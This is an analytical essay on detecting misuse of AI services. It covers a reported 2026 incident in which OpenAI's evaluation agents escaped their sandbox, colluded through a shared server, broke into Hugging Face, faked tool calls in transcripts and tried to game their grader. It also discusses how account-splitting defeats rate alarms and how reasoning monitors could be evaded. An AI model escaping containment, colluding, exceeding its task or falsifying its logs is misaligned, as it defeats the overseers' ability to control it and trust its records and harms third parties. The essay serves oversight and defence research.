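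The delay let the campaign collect more answers. It sent about 1,640 requests a week, so it would have collected about 4,900 answers by the third week. Khilar trained a small model on such answers to measure how much the extra ones helped. The first week's answers improved its score on a mathematics test by 8.8 percentage points, and three weeks' answers improved it by 12.7. The attacker had therefore gained more than two-thirds of the three-week improvement by the time of the earlier alarm.

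In the design period, the same monitor caught the campaign that mixed in ordinary requests after three weeks under the weekly rule and 15 weeks under the cumulative rule. In the later weeks, neither rule typically caught it within 16 weeks. Khilar did not test the cumulative rule with the best group monitor, so it is unclear how much accumulating evidence over several weeks would help when the weekly signal is stronger.

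The test was also much easier than real monitoring, because colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. When their share was 2.5% or less, no monitor detected them well at an acceptable false-alarm rate. The group monitors also flagged innocent coordination. A customer running a standard mathematics test from ten accounts set them off about as often as a distillation campaign did.

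Slow growth in a campaign reduced detection even more, because the campaign became part of the past weeks that the monitor treated as normal. The best monitor's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the other two monitors' rates fell to almost zero. Khilar suggests keeping a fixed copy of older data alongside the updated baseline, and combining the monitors with other evidence that links accounts. When Khilar supplied the identities of 30% of a campaign's accounts, the best method for grouping accounts found at least 96% of all the campaign's accounts, but it also needed the total number of accounts.

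## Which alerts came before the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in, and why did they not stop it?

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents in an internal evaluation environment with reduced safeguards. It later published a technical report that gives the dates of its alerts and describes how staff responded, details that most published misuse cases leave out.

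The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must find and use security flaws in software. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that block hacking by customers, and without the system prompts and automatic reviews that discourage risky actions in its products. A research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and never meant to release, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a commercial model, also took part. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but they could all reach Artifactory, an internal server that supplies software packages. They learned to use it to leave each other messages and get onto the internet.

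This setting limits what the incident can show about monitoring customers. There were no customer accounts with a usual pattern of activity, and the alerts came from tools that monitor computers and networks, not from misuse classifiers. The agents were also supposed to be hacking, so activity that would look alarming from a small web-design firm was routine here. But OpenAI knew each agent's task and could stop a test without cutting off a paying customer, so acting on a doubtful alert should have been less disruptive than usual.

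OpenAI argues that its production safeguards would have flagged the high-risk output from ExploitGym as unsafe. But a classifier that looks for hacking would probably also flag an agent doing the test honestly, so this doesn't show that it could have distinguished the escape from honest work on the test. OpenAI's preliminary experiments with automatic review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run, are more relevant. Automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

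### The alerts in order

| Date | Signal | Type | Conclusion and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet | Seen by staff, duration not stated | Not stated |
| June 27 | Port sweep | Burst | Traced to the test, which continued |
| July 4–5 | Server outage, then an alert | Sustained load | Server compromised; staff rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7 |
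| July 19 | Unusual identity-related calls | Burst | Traced to the test, which staff began stopping; linked to Hugging Face on July 20 |

On May 12, an agent left the first message on the server, asking whether any other agent had a file that was missing from its task. Two weeks later, agents got onto the internet through the same server. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access at about that time, but the messages continued. The persistent model's training began on June 11, according to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. That model had access to the server while the messages were there. Shutting the channel in May might therefore have changed what the model learned, although OpenAI found that agents had also improvised ways to communicate elsewhere in training.

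On the evening of June 26, agents gained administrator rights on Artifactory. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about a *port sweep*, in which a program tries many network ports to see which services answer. OpenAI doesn't say how long the sweep lasted, but such scans are usually brief. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI doesn't explain this advice, but perhaps scanning a network seemed normal for a hacking test.

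The agents went on using the server heavily for another week, until it went down late on July 4. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 5. While restoring the server, responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that somebody had taken administrator control, and they opened a security incident almost nine days after the agents had gained that control. OpenAI does not report any alarm triggered by the days of high load.

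The response was much stronger this time. Staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws they had found and had a rebuilt server running early on July 6. But OpenAI says that the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, even though responders had found it on June 27. The repairs addressed the break-in to the server but did not stop agents from using the server to communicate. Less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents were back on the internet, and by the end of July 8 they had a new message board.

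Early on July 11, two weeks after the port-sweep alert, an agent obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face's systems. That afternoon the agents ran their own commands on those systems, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator control of several groups of servers. OpenAI reports no alert of its own during the three days of the break-in.

The next alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, six days after the Hugging Face break-in had ended, and concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The security tool flagged unusual calls to the system that manages identities and permissions. OpenAI doesn't say how many calls there were, so the alert may have been triggered more by the kind of call than by the number. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the intervening five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security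 tool.

No alarm alerted OpenAI that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI, a customer, asked the next day whether its own data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

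### What one agent's record could show

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days of work at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so OpenAI's account is the only source for the history of the alerts.

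Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between July 8 and 13, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. That is roughly 58 messages and files per agent over five days, which might not stand out in any one agent's record. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those on the board were at most about 6% of the total, and averaging over all agents would have made their activity look smaller.

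The server was a better unit to watch. Within a few hours of the first message on July 8, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages, more than two days before the first leak at Hugging Face. The message rate peaked on July 11, when the attack was already under way, so an alarm set to go off only near the peak would have been too late. A count would also have had to separate messages from ordinary use of the server, and the board's raw record had about 1.2 million entries.

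The agents divided up the work, so any one transcript was a poor guide to what the group was doing. They were mostly trying to fool the program that scored their tests, and they attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how that program worked. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, who often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt at the test but would tell the others something useful. To someone who hadn't seen the agents' messages to each other, such an experiment could look like a clumsy failure.

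Transcripts were also not fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues studied roughly 1,300 and found that in about 7% of them an agent had faked at least one tool call, so the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. All the cases they saw were small, and the agent's steps to set up the fake were still visible. OpenAI writes that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they describe different runs or different logs.

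Even a single transcript could reveal a lot, because the agents were often frank in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Agents also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and joined in anyway. A monitor that read this could have recognised that an agent supposed to be working alone was not, even without understanding the whole operation.

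Reading everything is expensive, though. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

### Hugging Face's own alerts

Hugging Face could not see the agents' reasoning, only what they did to its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its software uses a language model to separate security signals from everyday noise, and it detected the break-in by correlating several of those signals.

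Hugging Face's later timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), gives a less favorable account of the alerts. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several layers of the company's security tools produced signals during the attack, but the alerts were not given the severity they deserved, and nobody connected them while the attack was running. The two accounts are compatible if the correlation that exposed the break-in came late. The agents' last recorded action came on the afternoon of July 13, about 58 hours after the first leak and after the security team had cut off their access.

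The timeline reconstructs about 17,600 actions by the agents, including those on other companies' systems on the way to Hugging Face:

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Breaking in and spreading |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data and cleaning up |

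As noze points out, 44% of the actions fell on a single day. Despite this clear burst, volume would have given little advance warning, because the day before the break-in was one of the quietest and activity rose almost sevenfold only on the day itself.

Most individual events were weak evidence. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face describing how it had to correlate thousands of faint signals across several systems, with the path that worked hidden among thousands that failed. Rob T. Lee, who helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), writes in a post for the training organisation SANS that the early probes each fell below the threshold at which staff would look further. Lee says the post-mortem, which Hugging Face's team reviewed, covers how to tune detection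 for agents that act in parallel and in bursts.

Lee also recommends decoys, such as fake credentials that no legitimate user has reason to touch. A decoy largely avoids the problem of choosing a window, because a single use is strong evidence by itself. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires.

Since the break-in, Hugging Face has changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. July 11 was a Saturday, and OpenAI's alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 also fell on weekends, but neither company has said that weekend staffing was a cause. Faster paging would help only if the system also rated the signals as severe, which it failed to do in July.

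### Would monitoring the agents' reasoning have stopped it?

OpenAI already had software that read models' chains of thought, but had focused it on coding agents used inside the company, not on research tests like ExploitGym. It has since extended this monitoring to training and evaluation. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

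OpenAI made this claim in retrospect, about a system it expanded after the incident, when it knew what to look for. The company doesn't say which activity would have triggered the page, or how often the system raises false alarms. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim. It is believable because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing, but a model that left such thoughts out of its written reasoning would be harder to catch.

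Paging responders also doesn't ensure that they will stop a run. On June 27, responders received an alert, investigated it, found the message board and let the run continue. OpenAI's new rule addresses this more directly than the monitoring does. If the teams that receive a page can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule would have required the on-call staff in June to show that the test was safe to continue, instead of letting it run because nobody had shown that it had to stop.

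The rule will be disruptive if false alarms are common. Suppose a batch of 20,000 agents behaves properly and the monitor wrongly pages staff about one in 1,000 of them. Staff would have 20 alerts to investigate, with half an hour for each before the test has to stop. OpenAI can probably tolerate these interruptions to its own research more easily than pausing customers.

The same review of written reasoning also gives some support to slower measures. Looking back over one of the training runs behind the persistent model, OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed parts of their environment outside their task. Weekly averages would show a trend like that well before any break-in. But tracking only an overall rate can miss a rise in serious misuse. In the same review, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, while the more serious kind, such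 as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

### Misjudged alerts, or alerts that nobody joined up

One explanation is that the brief alerts were good evidence and staff misjudged them. Horatau (2026), a security engineer, takes a similar view in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, arguing that the incident looks much more like a major failure of security operations than a story about what AI can do. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

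The port-sweep alert was probably weak evidence when it went off, and was useful mainly because it prompted an investigation that found much stronger evidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one hacking test in 20 goes seriously out of bounds, and a port sweep occurs in 80% of those tests and 40% of the others. The alert then raises the probability that a test is seriously out of bounds only from 5% to about 10%. Suppose responders also find agents using a server as a message board and a route through the network, which happens in half of the out-of-bounds tests and 1% of the others. If the two signs are independent within each group of tests, the probability rises to about 84%.

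The other explanation is that the signals became meaningful only in combination. This fits Hugging Face well, since its evidence was thousands of small events, most of them failed attempts, but it fits OpenAI less well. OpenAI's team in May and its responders in June had each seen agents communicating without permission, and the July outage involved the same server. Connecting these three observations didn't require CUSUM or any other way of accumulating weak evidence. A shared record of earlier incidents might have been enough, if the people deciding what to fix on July 5 had read it.

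Stopping the run on June 27 might not have prevented the break-in, either. The agents were back on the internet within two days of a full server rebuild, so they would probably have escaped a later test too. To prevent that, OpenAI would have had to conclude that its agents were working together and looking for ways out, and keep the tests offline until it had dealt with both problems. The facts it had by June 27 supported that conclusion, so misjudgement better explains OpenAI's part.

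That judgement benefits from knowing which alerts mattered. OpenAI hasn't published how many other port sweeps, outages and odd identity calls its staff investigated that summer and rightly dismissed. Letting the test continue was careless if there were three, but if there were 3,000, the alert was easy to underrate, although what the responders found when they investigated it was not.

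## How far does the evidence from trading carry over to AI monitoring?

OpenAI's responders traced the June port sweep to a particular test and found out what its agents had been doing. A dealer who notices a run of purchases can't learn anything like that about the buyers. Traders and AI users also differ in what they lose by acting quickly, how the truth about their actions later comes out, and what they have to fear. These differences affect how far AI providers can rely on the most relevant result from finance, which is that some measures detect insiders who have only a few days to act but miss those who have weeks.

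### What the observer sees

Spreads, price impact and Kyle's lambda have no direct counterpart in an AI service, because they depend on how dealers or prices react to orders, and an AI service has no dealers or market prices. Order imbalance is calculated from the orders themselves, and a rough equivalent would be the share of an account's requests that concern one narrow task. Order imbalance was also the measure that held up best in Ahern's tests. Ahern takes this to mean that dealers do not adjust their prices and quotes to informed trading in the way many theories assume. If that is right, an AI provider loses little by lacking the measures that depend on dealers or prices.

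An AI provider's position is closer to that of the self-regulator FINRA, which can see who placed each order. In FINRA's podcast *Insider Trading Detection* (2024), two leaders of its detection programme describe a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail, which records every stage of each order in almost real time. FINRA can search it without first asking brokers for data on a limited period.

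Unlike FINRA, an AI provider can often read what a customer is trying to do. But FINRA covers all US trading in stocks, options and bonds, while a provider sees only its own service. If someone splits a job between two companies' models, each company has only part of the record. Brokers also have to check who their customers are, whereas AI providers have found thousands of fraudulent accounts at a time.

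A dealer who can't recognise returning customers has to rely on the recent flow of orders, but anyone with account records can add up weak evidence about one person over months or years. The SEC's Market Abuse Unit, formed in 2010, works this way. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Data Analysis in Insider Trading Investigations* (2019) describes the unit's "trader-based" approach, which starts with traders instead of one company's shares and looks for those who have bought several of the same securities and may share a source of information. According to Fortune (2016), the unit searches 15 years of data for people who repeatedly made well-timed trades before corporate news.

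A long record helps distinguish informed investors from lucky ones. Suppose one innocent purchase in 20 happens to come just before good news. If a million innocent investors each buy once, about 50,000 of them will look well informed. If each makes ten purchases, only about three investors will have six or more that are well timed. The count of well-timed purchases covers years, but each purchase is a brief event, so the count is a long-run statistic built from bursts.

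This approach can't find someone who trades on a single secret. By late 2016 it had led to nine cases, around 7% of the insider trading cases the SEC had brought since 2014. Still, the ability to recognise accounts and read their content is a reason to use long windows for individual accounts rather than averages across all users, which discard that information.

### What haste costs

In the single-round example from Kyle's model, an insider who knows that a share is worth $3 more than its price expects to make $2,250 by buying 1,500 shares. Buying 3,000 at once would push the price up by the full $3, on average, and leave no profit. An insider with enough time therefore has a reason to trade slowly, even if nobody is looking for insider trading.

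Unlike traders, AI users don't pay more for acting quickly. If a provider charges a fixed price per token, sending a million requests tonight costs no more than spreading them over a month. Speed has a downside for the user only if the provider monitors for it or sets *rate limits*, which cap the number of requests an account can send in a given time.

An AI user, unlike an activist investor, also saves nothing by waiting for a busy day. A provider that monitors individual accounts therefore has less reason to expect warning signs to be weakest when misuse is heaviest.

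People who misuse AI without expecting anyone to notice should be less careful about speed than insider traders with the same amount of time, and acting quickly doesn't move a market price against them. Both differences make bursts of misuse more likely. But honest AI customers don't have to worry about moving a price either. A pension fund selling a large holding will often spread the sale over several days to avoid pushing the price down, while a retailer that needs 50,000 product descriptions translated can send them all overnight. Innocent bursts in volume may therefore be more common in AI use than in trading, which makes a burst of suspicious content better evidence of misuse than a burst of requests.

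Some misuse has a deadline. A stolen password stops working when its owner changes it, and a software flaw becomes less useful once the victim fixes it. The link between urgency and detection is most likely to carry over to cases like these. It is a poor guide to misuse that can proceed at almost any pace, such as planning experiments on a virus or running a romance scam.

### How an alarm raises the cost of misuse

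Suppose someone wants to send a million requests in 20 days, perhaps to train a rival model on the answers. That is 50,000 requests a day, and a single account could send them all if nobody objected. Now suppose the provider investigates any account that sends more than 500 requests in a day. To avoid the alarm, the attacker needs 50,000/500 = 100 accounts. In general,

accounts needed = total requests / (days × daily limit).

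| Time to send a million requests | Requests per day | Accounts needed at 500 a day each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 days | 200,000 | 400 |
| 20 days | 50,000 | 100 |
| 100 days | 10,000 | 20 |

The alarm doesn't go off in any of these cases, so it would record no detections. But to avoid setting it off, the attacker has to use 100 accounts instead of one, and may need many different payment cards, email addresses or phone numbers to open them. An attacker who wants to use fewer accounts has to take longer.

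Each extra account also gives the provider another chance to discover the scheme. If the provider has an independent 1% chance of discovering each account by other means, it has a 63% chance of discovering at least one of the 100. It can then look for accounts with the same payment details or similar prompts. Monitors that compare requests across accounts would also have more accounts to compare.

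Keeping the limit secret means a cautious attacker needs even more accounts. An attacker who knows only that the limit is between 200 and 500 requests a day has to stay at 200 to be safe, and so needs 250 accounts.

Small jobs don't set off the alarm. The break-in at the web-design firm took 300 requests. Even on a working day, when the firm sends its usual 200, the total would be 500, which isn't enough to trigger it. But the alarm would go off when the retailer sends its 50,000 translations. The provider could exempt customers whose identity it has checked, but those customers' keys would then be more valuable to thieves.

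Companies that copy models already spread their requests over thousands of accounts, so some attackers are willing to go to this trouble. Others may not be, so a burst alarm can be worth keeping even if it rarely catches anyone. This argument applies to large jobs, not to brief break-ins.

### Working back from the news

Another advantage in finance is that many secrets become public on a known date. When a company announces a takeover, investigators learn what the secret was and when it became public. Braine explains in *FINRA Plays a Vital Role in Exposing Insider Trading* that FINRA looks every day for news that has moved a price sharply, then examines earlier trading in the company's stocks, options and bonds. According to Ahern, FINRA's SONAR software monitors news feeds, company filings and market data, and human investigators follow up the events it flags.

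An investigation takes roughly six to eight months. FINRA narrows the millions of trades around an announcement to the most suspicious accounts, and gathers information from companies and brokers about the events leading up to the news. It then looks for connections between the traders and the people who knew the news in advance, using evidence such as social media and geographic proximity. In 2023, it sent more than 450 referrals to the SEC and other authorities.

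Once the SEC has evidence against one person, it looks at that person's trades before other announcements and at other people who traded before the same announcement. Ahern writes that the SEC finds these associates through phone and email records, interviews and sometimes wiretaps. Freshfields, a law firm, writes that combining event analysis with network mapping can connect trades that look unrelated because people made them in different securities or through different accounts.

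Other cases begin with tips. In *Becker Meets Kyle*, a draft study of how insiders trade, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2019) counted 187 SEC cases from 2011 to 2015. A quarter of them (47) came through the whistleblower programme.

Sometimes asking a question is enough to uncover misconduct. After the oil company BP agreed to buy TravelCenters, whose shares rose by more than 70%, FINRA sent BP a request for information. Braine recounts that a BP manager who had worked on the deal mentioned the request to her husband, who confessed a week later that he had bought TravelCenters shares because of what he had learned from her about the deal. He had made $1.7 million. An AI provider could similarly ask an account's owner about strange activity, and the owner may be able to confirm that someone has stolen the key.

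Knowing the date is particularly useful for finding bursts. In the earlier example, a provider that checked a million accounts all month needed a threshold of 5.7 and caught the 4-hour burst 61% of the time. If the provider knows from an incident report which four hours to check, it can lower the threshold to 4.75 and still expect only one false alarm. The detection rate then rises to 89%. If it can also narrow the search to 10,000 accounts, perhaps because their messages mention the victim's software, the threshold falls to 3.7 and the detection rate rises to 99%. The date alone doesn't improve detection based on the monthly total, because that method already involved only one check per account.

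### What a review of AI logs would need

Much AI misuse has no equivalent of the announcement day in trading. A company that discovers a break-in can often date it, but people who talk to fake profiles on a dating app may never learn that a model wrote the messages, and a developer that copies a rival's model has no reason to disclose it. A provider that starts from known incidents will therefore learn more about break-ins than about fraud or copying.

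*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes incident investigation in AI oversight, along with audits before release and monitoring during use. A review like FINRA's would first need logs that go back to before the harm began. If a company discovers a theft 60 days after it happened and the provider deletes its logs after 30, the logs from the time of the theft will be gone.

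An AI provider would also need a way to connect the incident to an account. FINRA can find out who knew about a merger, which gives it a list of possible sources of a leak. An AI provider has no such list, but it can search its logs for the victim's server addresses, a stolen credential or a fragment of the malware. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI made the connection when it found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files. Such a search works only if the victim shares these details and the provider can link accounts that belong to the same person.

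The reviewers would then have to run the same search on a period without an incident. Suppose 40 accounts mentioned the victim in the week before a break-in. That would be striking if two accounts did so in a normal week, but not if 35 did.

Finally, they would need to know how much their search misses. When AISI used a monitor to look for models cheating in its tests, its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed by running it on examples of cheating they had found by hand. They still describe the number of attempts they detected as a lower bound.

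A provider that did this for many incidents would have something close to the prosecution records that made the finance studies possible. It could then check whether each known case would have stood out most in an hour, a day or a month of the account's activity.

### Insiders who fear prosecution

Real insiders have to worry about regulators as well as about moving the price. In *Legal risk and insider trading*, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2024) tested whether legal risk affects how insiders trade. They used data from 530 SEC investigations, which cover more than 6,500 trades in 975 companies between 1995 and 2018.

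Kacperczyk and Pagnotta start with a model like Kyle's and add a regulator who screens for abnormal order flow. The insider expects a penalty proportional to the profit. Without that risk, the insider would trade more intensely as the announcement approached. The risk makes the insider trade less and do relatively more of the trading early, which flattens the burst before the announcement. The insider does this because a smoother pattern is less likely to lead to prosecution.

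To test this, they needed changes in legal risk that the traders had not caused. One came in 2014, when a US appeals court narrowed insider trading law in the case of Newman and Chiasson. The ruling mattered most to people who had received secrets through social connections and least to those who had learned them directly, so the researchers could compare the two groups. *Capital-Market Effects of Tipper-Tippee Insider Trading Law*, published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the decision as a surprise, so traders probably hadn't adjusted in advance.

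The other change increased the risk. Preet Bharara, the US Attorney for the Southern District of New York, became known for prosecuting insider trading aggressively and successfully. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta tested whether insiders in his district became more cautious during his tenure.

After the Newman ruling, the dollar volume of people trading on second-hand information rose by 0.308 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the usual differences between traders. During Bharara's tenure, insiders in his district traded less aggressively, and informed trading as a proportion of volume, on a normalised scale, fell by 66.9%. The value of the tips they acted on rose by 0.203 standard deviations relative to insiders elsewhere, as one would expect if small gains were no longer worth the risk.

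The evidence on timing is weaker. Insiders traded later when the risk fell and earlier when it rose, as the model predicts, but Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found a statistically significant effect only for the Newman ruling.

The sample consists of people the SEC pursued, who may have been less careful than those who escaped. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta argue that this makes their estimates too small, because people who ignore legal risk are more likely to get caught. They also looked separately at cases that came from exchanges, brokers and FINRA, in which unusual trading had probably exposed the insider. Even the insiders in these cases responded to both changes.

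The 2019 draft adds a comparison with traders in 19 investigations that judges had dismissed, who presumably worried less about prosecution. Compared with convicted traders who received small penalties, they spread their trades over less of the available time and traded larger amounts relative to normal volume. But 19 investigations is a small sample, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

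### Would people who misuse AI slow down?

If people who misuse AI respond like these insiders, a burst alarm will plausibly push some of them into slower activity. The study doesn't show this directly, because the Newman ruling and Bharara's appointment changed the risk of punishment, not how regulators searched for unusual trades. The link to bursts comes mainly from the model, and the timing results only partly confirm it.

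The penalties are also very different. Insider traders risk prison and fines that often exceed their profits, while many people who misuse AI risk only losing an account they can replace. They may not think it worth slowing down to avoid a ban. Others can't slow down, because the victim of a break-in could discover it before they finish.

Some people don't adapt even when the stakes are high. About 20% of the insiders in the 2019 draft each made all their trades in a single day, although most insiders had more time to act.

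Other insiders change who places the trades or which company they trade in, rather than how fast they trade. FINRA describes a managing director at J.P. Morgan who tipped off his father about a deal and then learned that FINRA was investigating his father's trades. He moved to another firm and passed on three more tips, but this time a friend of his father's placed the trades. In another case, an executive who knew that his own company was about to be sold bought options in a comparable company whose stock was likely to rise on the news, and made more than $100,000.

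The AI equivalents would be using someone else's account or switching to another company's model. A longer window on the original account would not help detect either. The provider would have to link the accounts to detect the first, and would need the other company's help to detect the second.

Slower misuse is still an improvement in some respects, since a data theft that takes a month instead of a night gives the victim more time to notice. But any adaptation makes it harder to judge an alarm by what it catches. Suppose 100 operators each run one operation a month, all in bursts, and a new alarm catches 60 of the operations. A year later, 30 operators have given up, 50 have slowed down and 20 still work in bursts. The alarm still catches 60% of the operations that come in bursts, but that is now only 12 a month. Detections have fallen by 80%, while the number of operations has fallen by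 30%.

A burst alarm alone would miss all 50 slow operators, but removing it because it caught so few people would give them a reason to speed up again. Adaptation therefore gives providers more reason to watch for slow changes while keeping the burst alarm. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta similarly argue that if better analysis of trading data leads insiders to trade in ways that are harder to detect, regulators have more reason to use sources that don't depend on trading patterns, such as whistleblowers.

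The finding about more valuable tips also suggests that if an alarm mostly discourages people who had little to gain, the remaining misuse could be more serious on average, even as total misuse falls.

### Models without a deadline

A model can misbehave without a deadline or a profit motive. Ahern could measure an insider's urgency in days, but a model may have no comparable measure. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says monitoring should detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. A mistake can recur at a steady rate for months, as when an agent misreads a date format and cancels the wrong booking about once a week. The urgency result gives no reason to expect a burst from such an agent.

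Speed is also weaker evidence of urgency in a model than in a person, because an agent can take thousands of actions in an hour on any long task, including an innocent one.

Something other than a deadline may put a model under pressure. In one of AISI's hacking tests, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Unlike a trader with inside information, it had no secret that was about to lose its value. It more likely kept looking for other ways to succeed because the honest ones didn't work.

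Monitoring may also get harder as models change. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A developer could run a rough equivalent of Ahern's test by giving a model some tasks it can solve and others it can't, then recording when any misbehaviour occurs. If misbehaviour on the impossible tasks came in bursts after repeated failures, it would make sense to check a short window after those failures. If it was spread evenly over both kinds of task, it would be better to track its rate over many runs.
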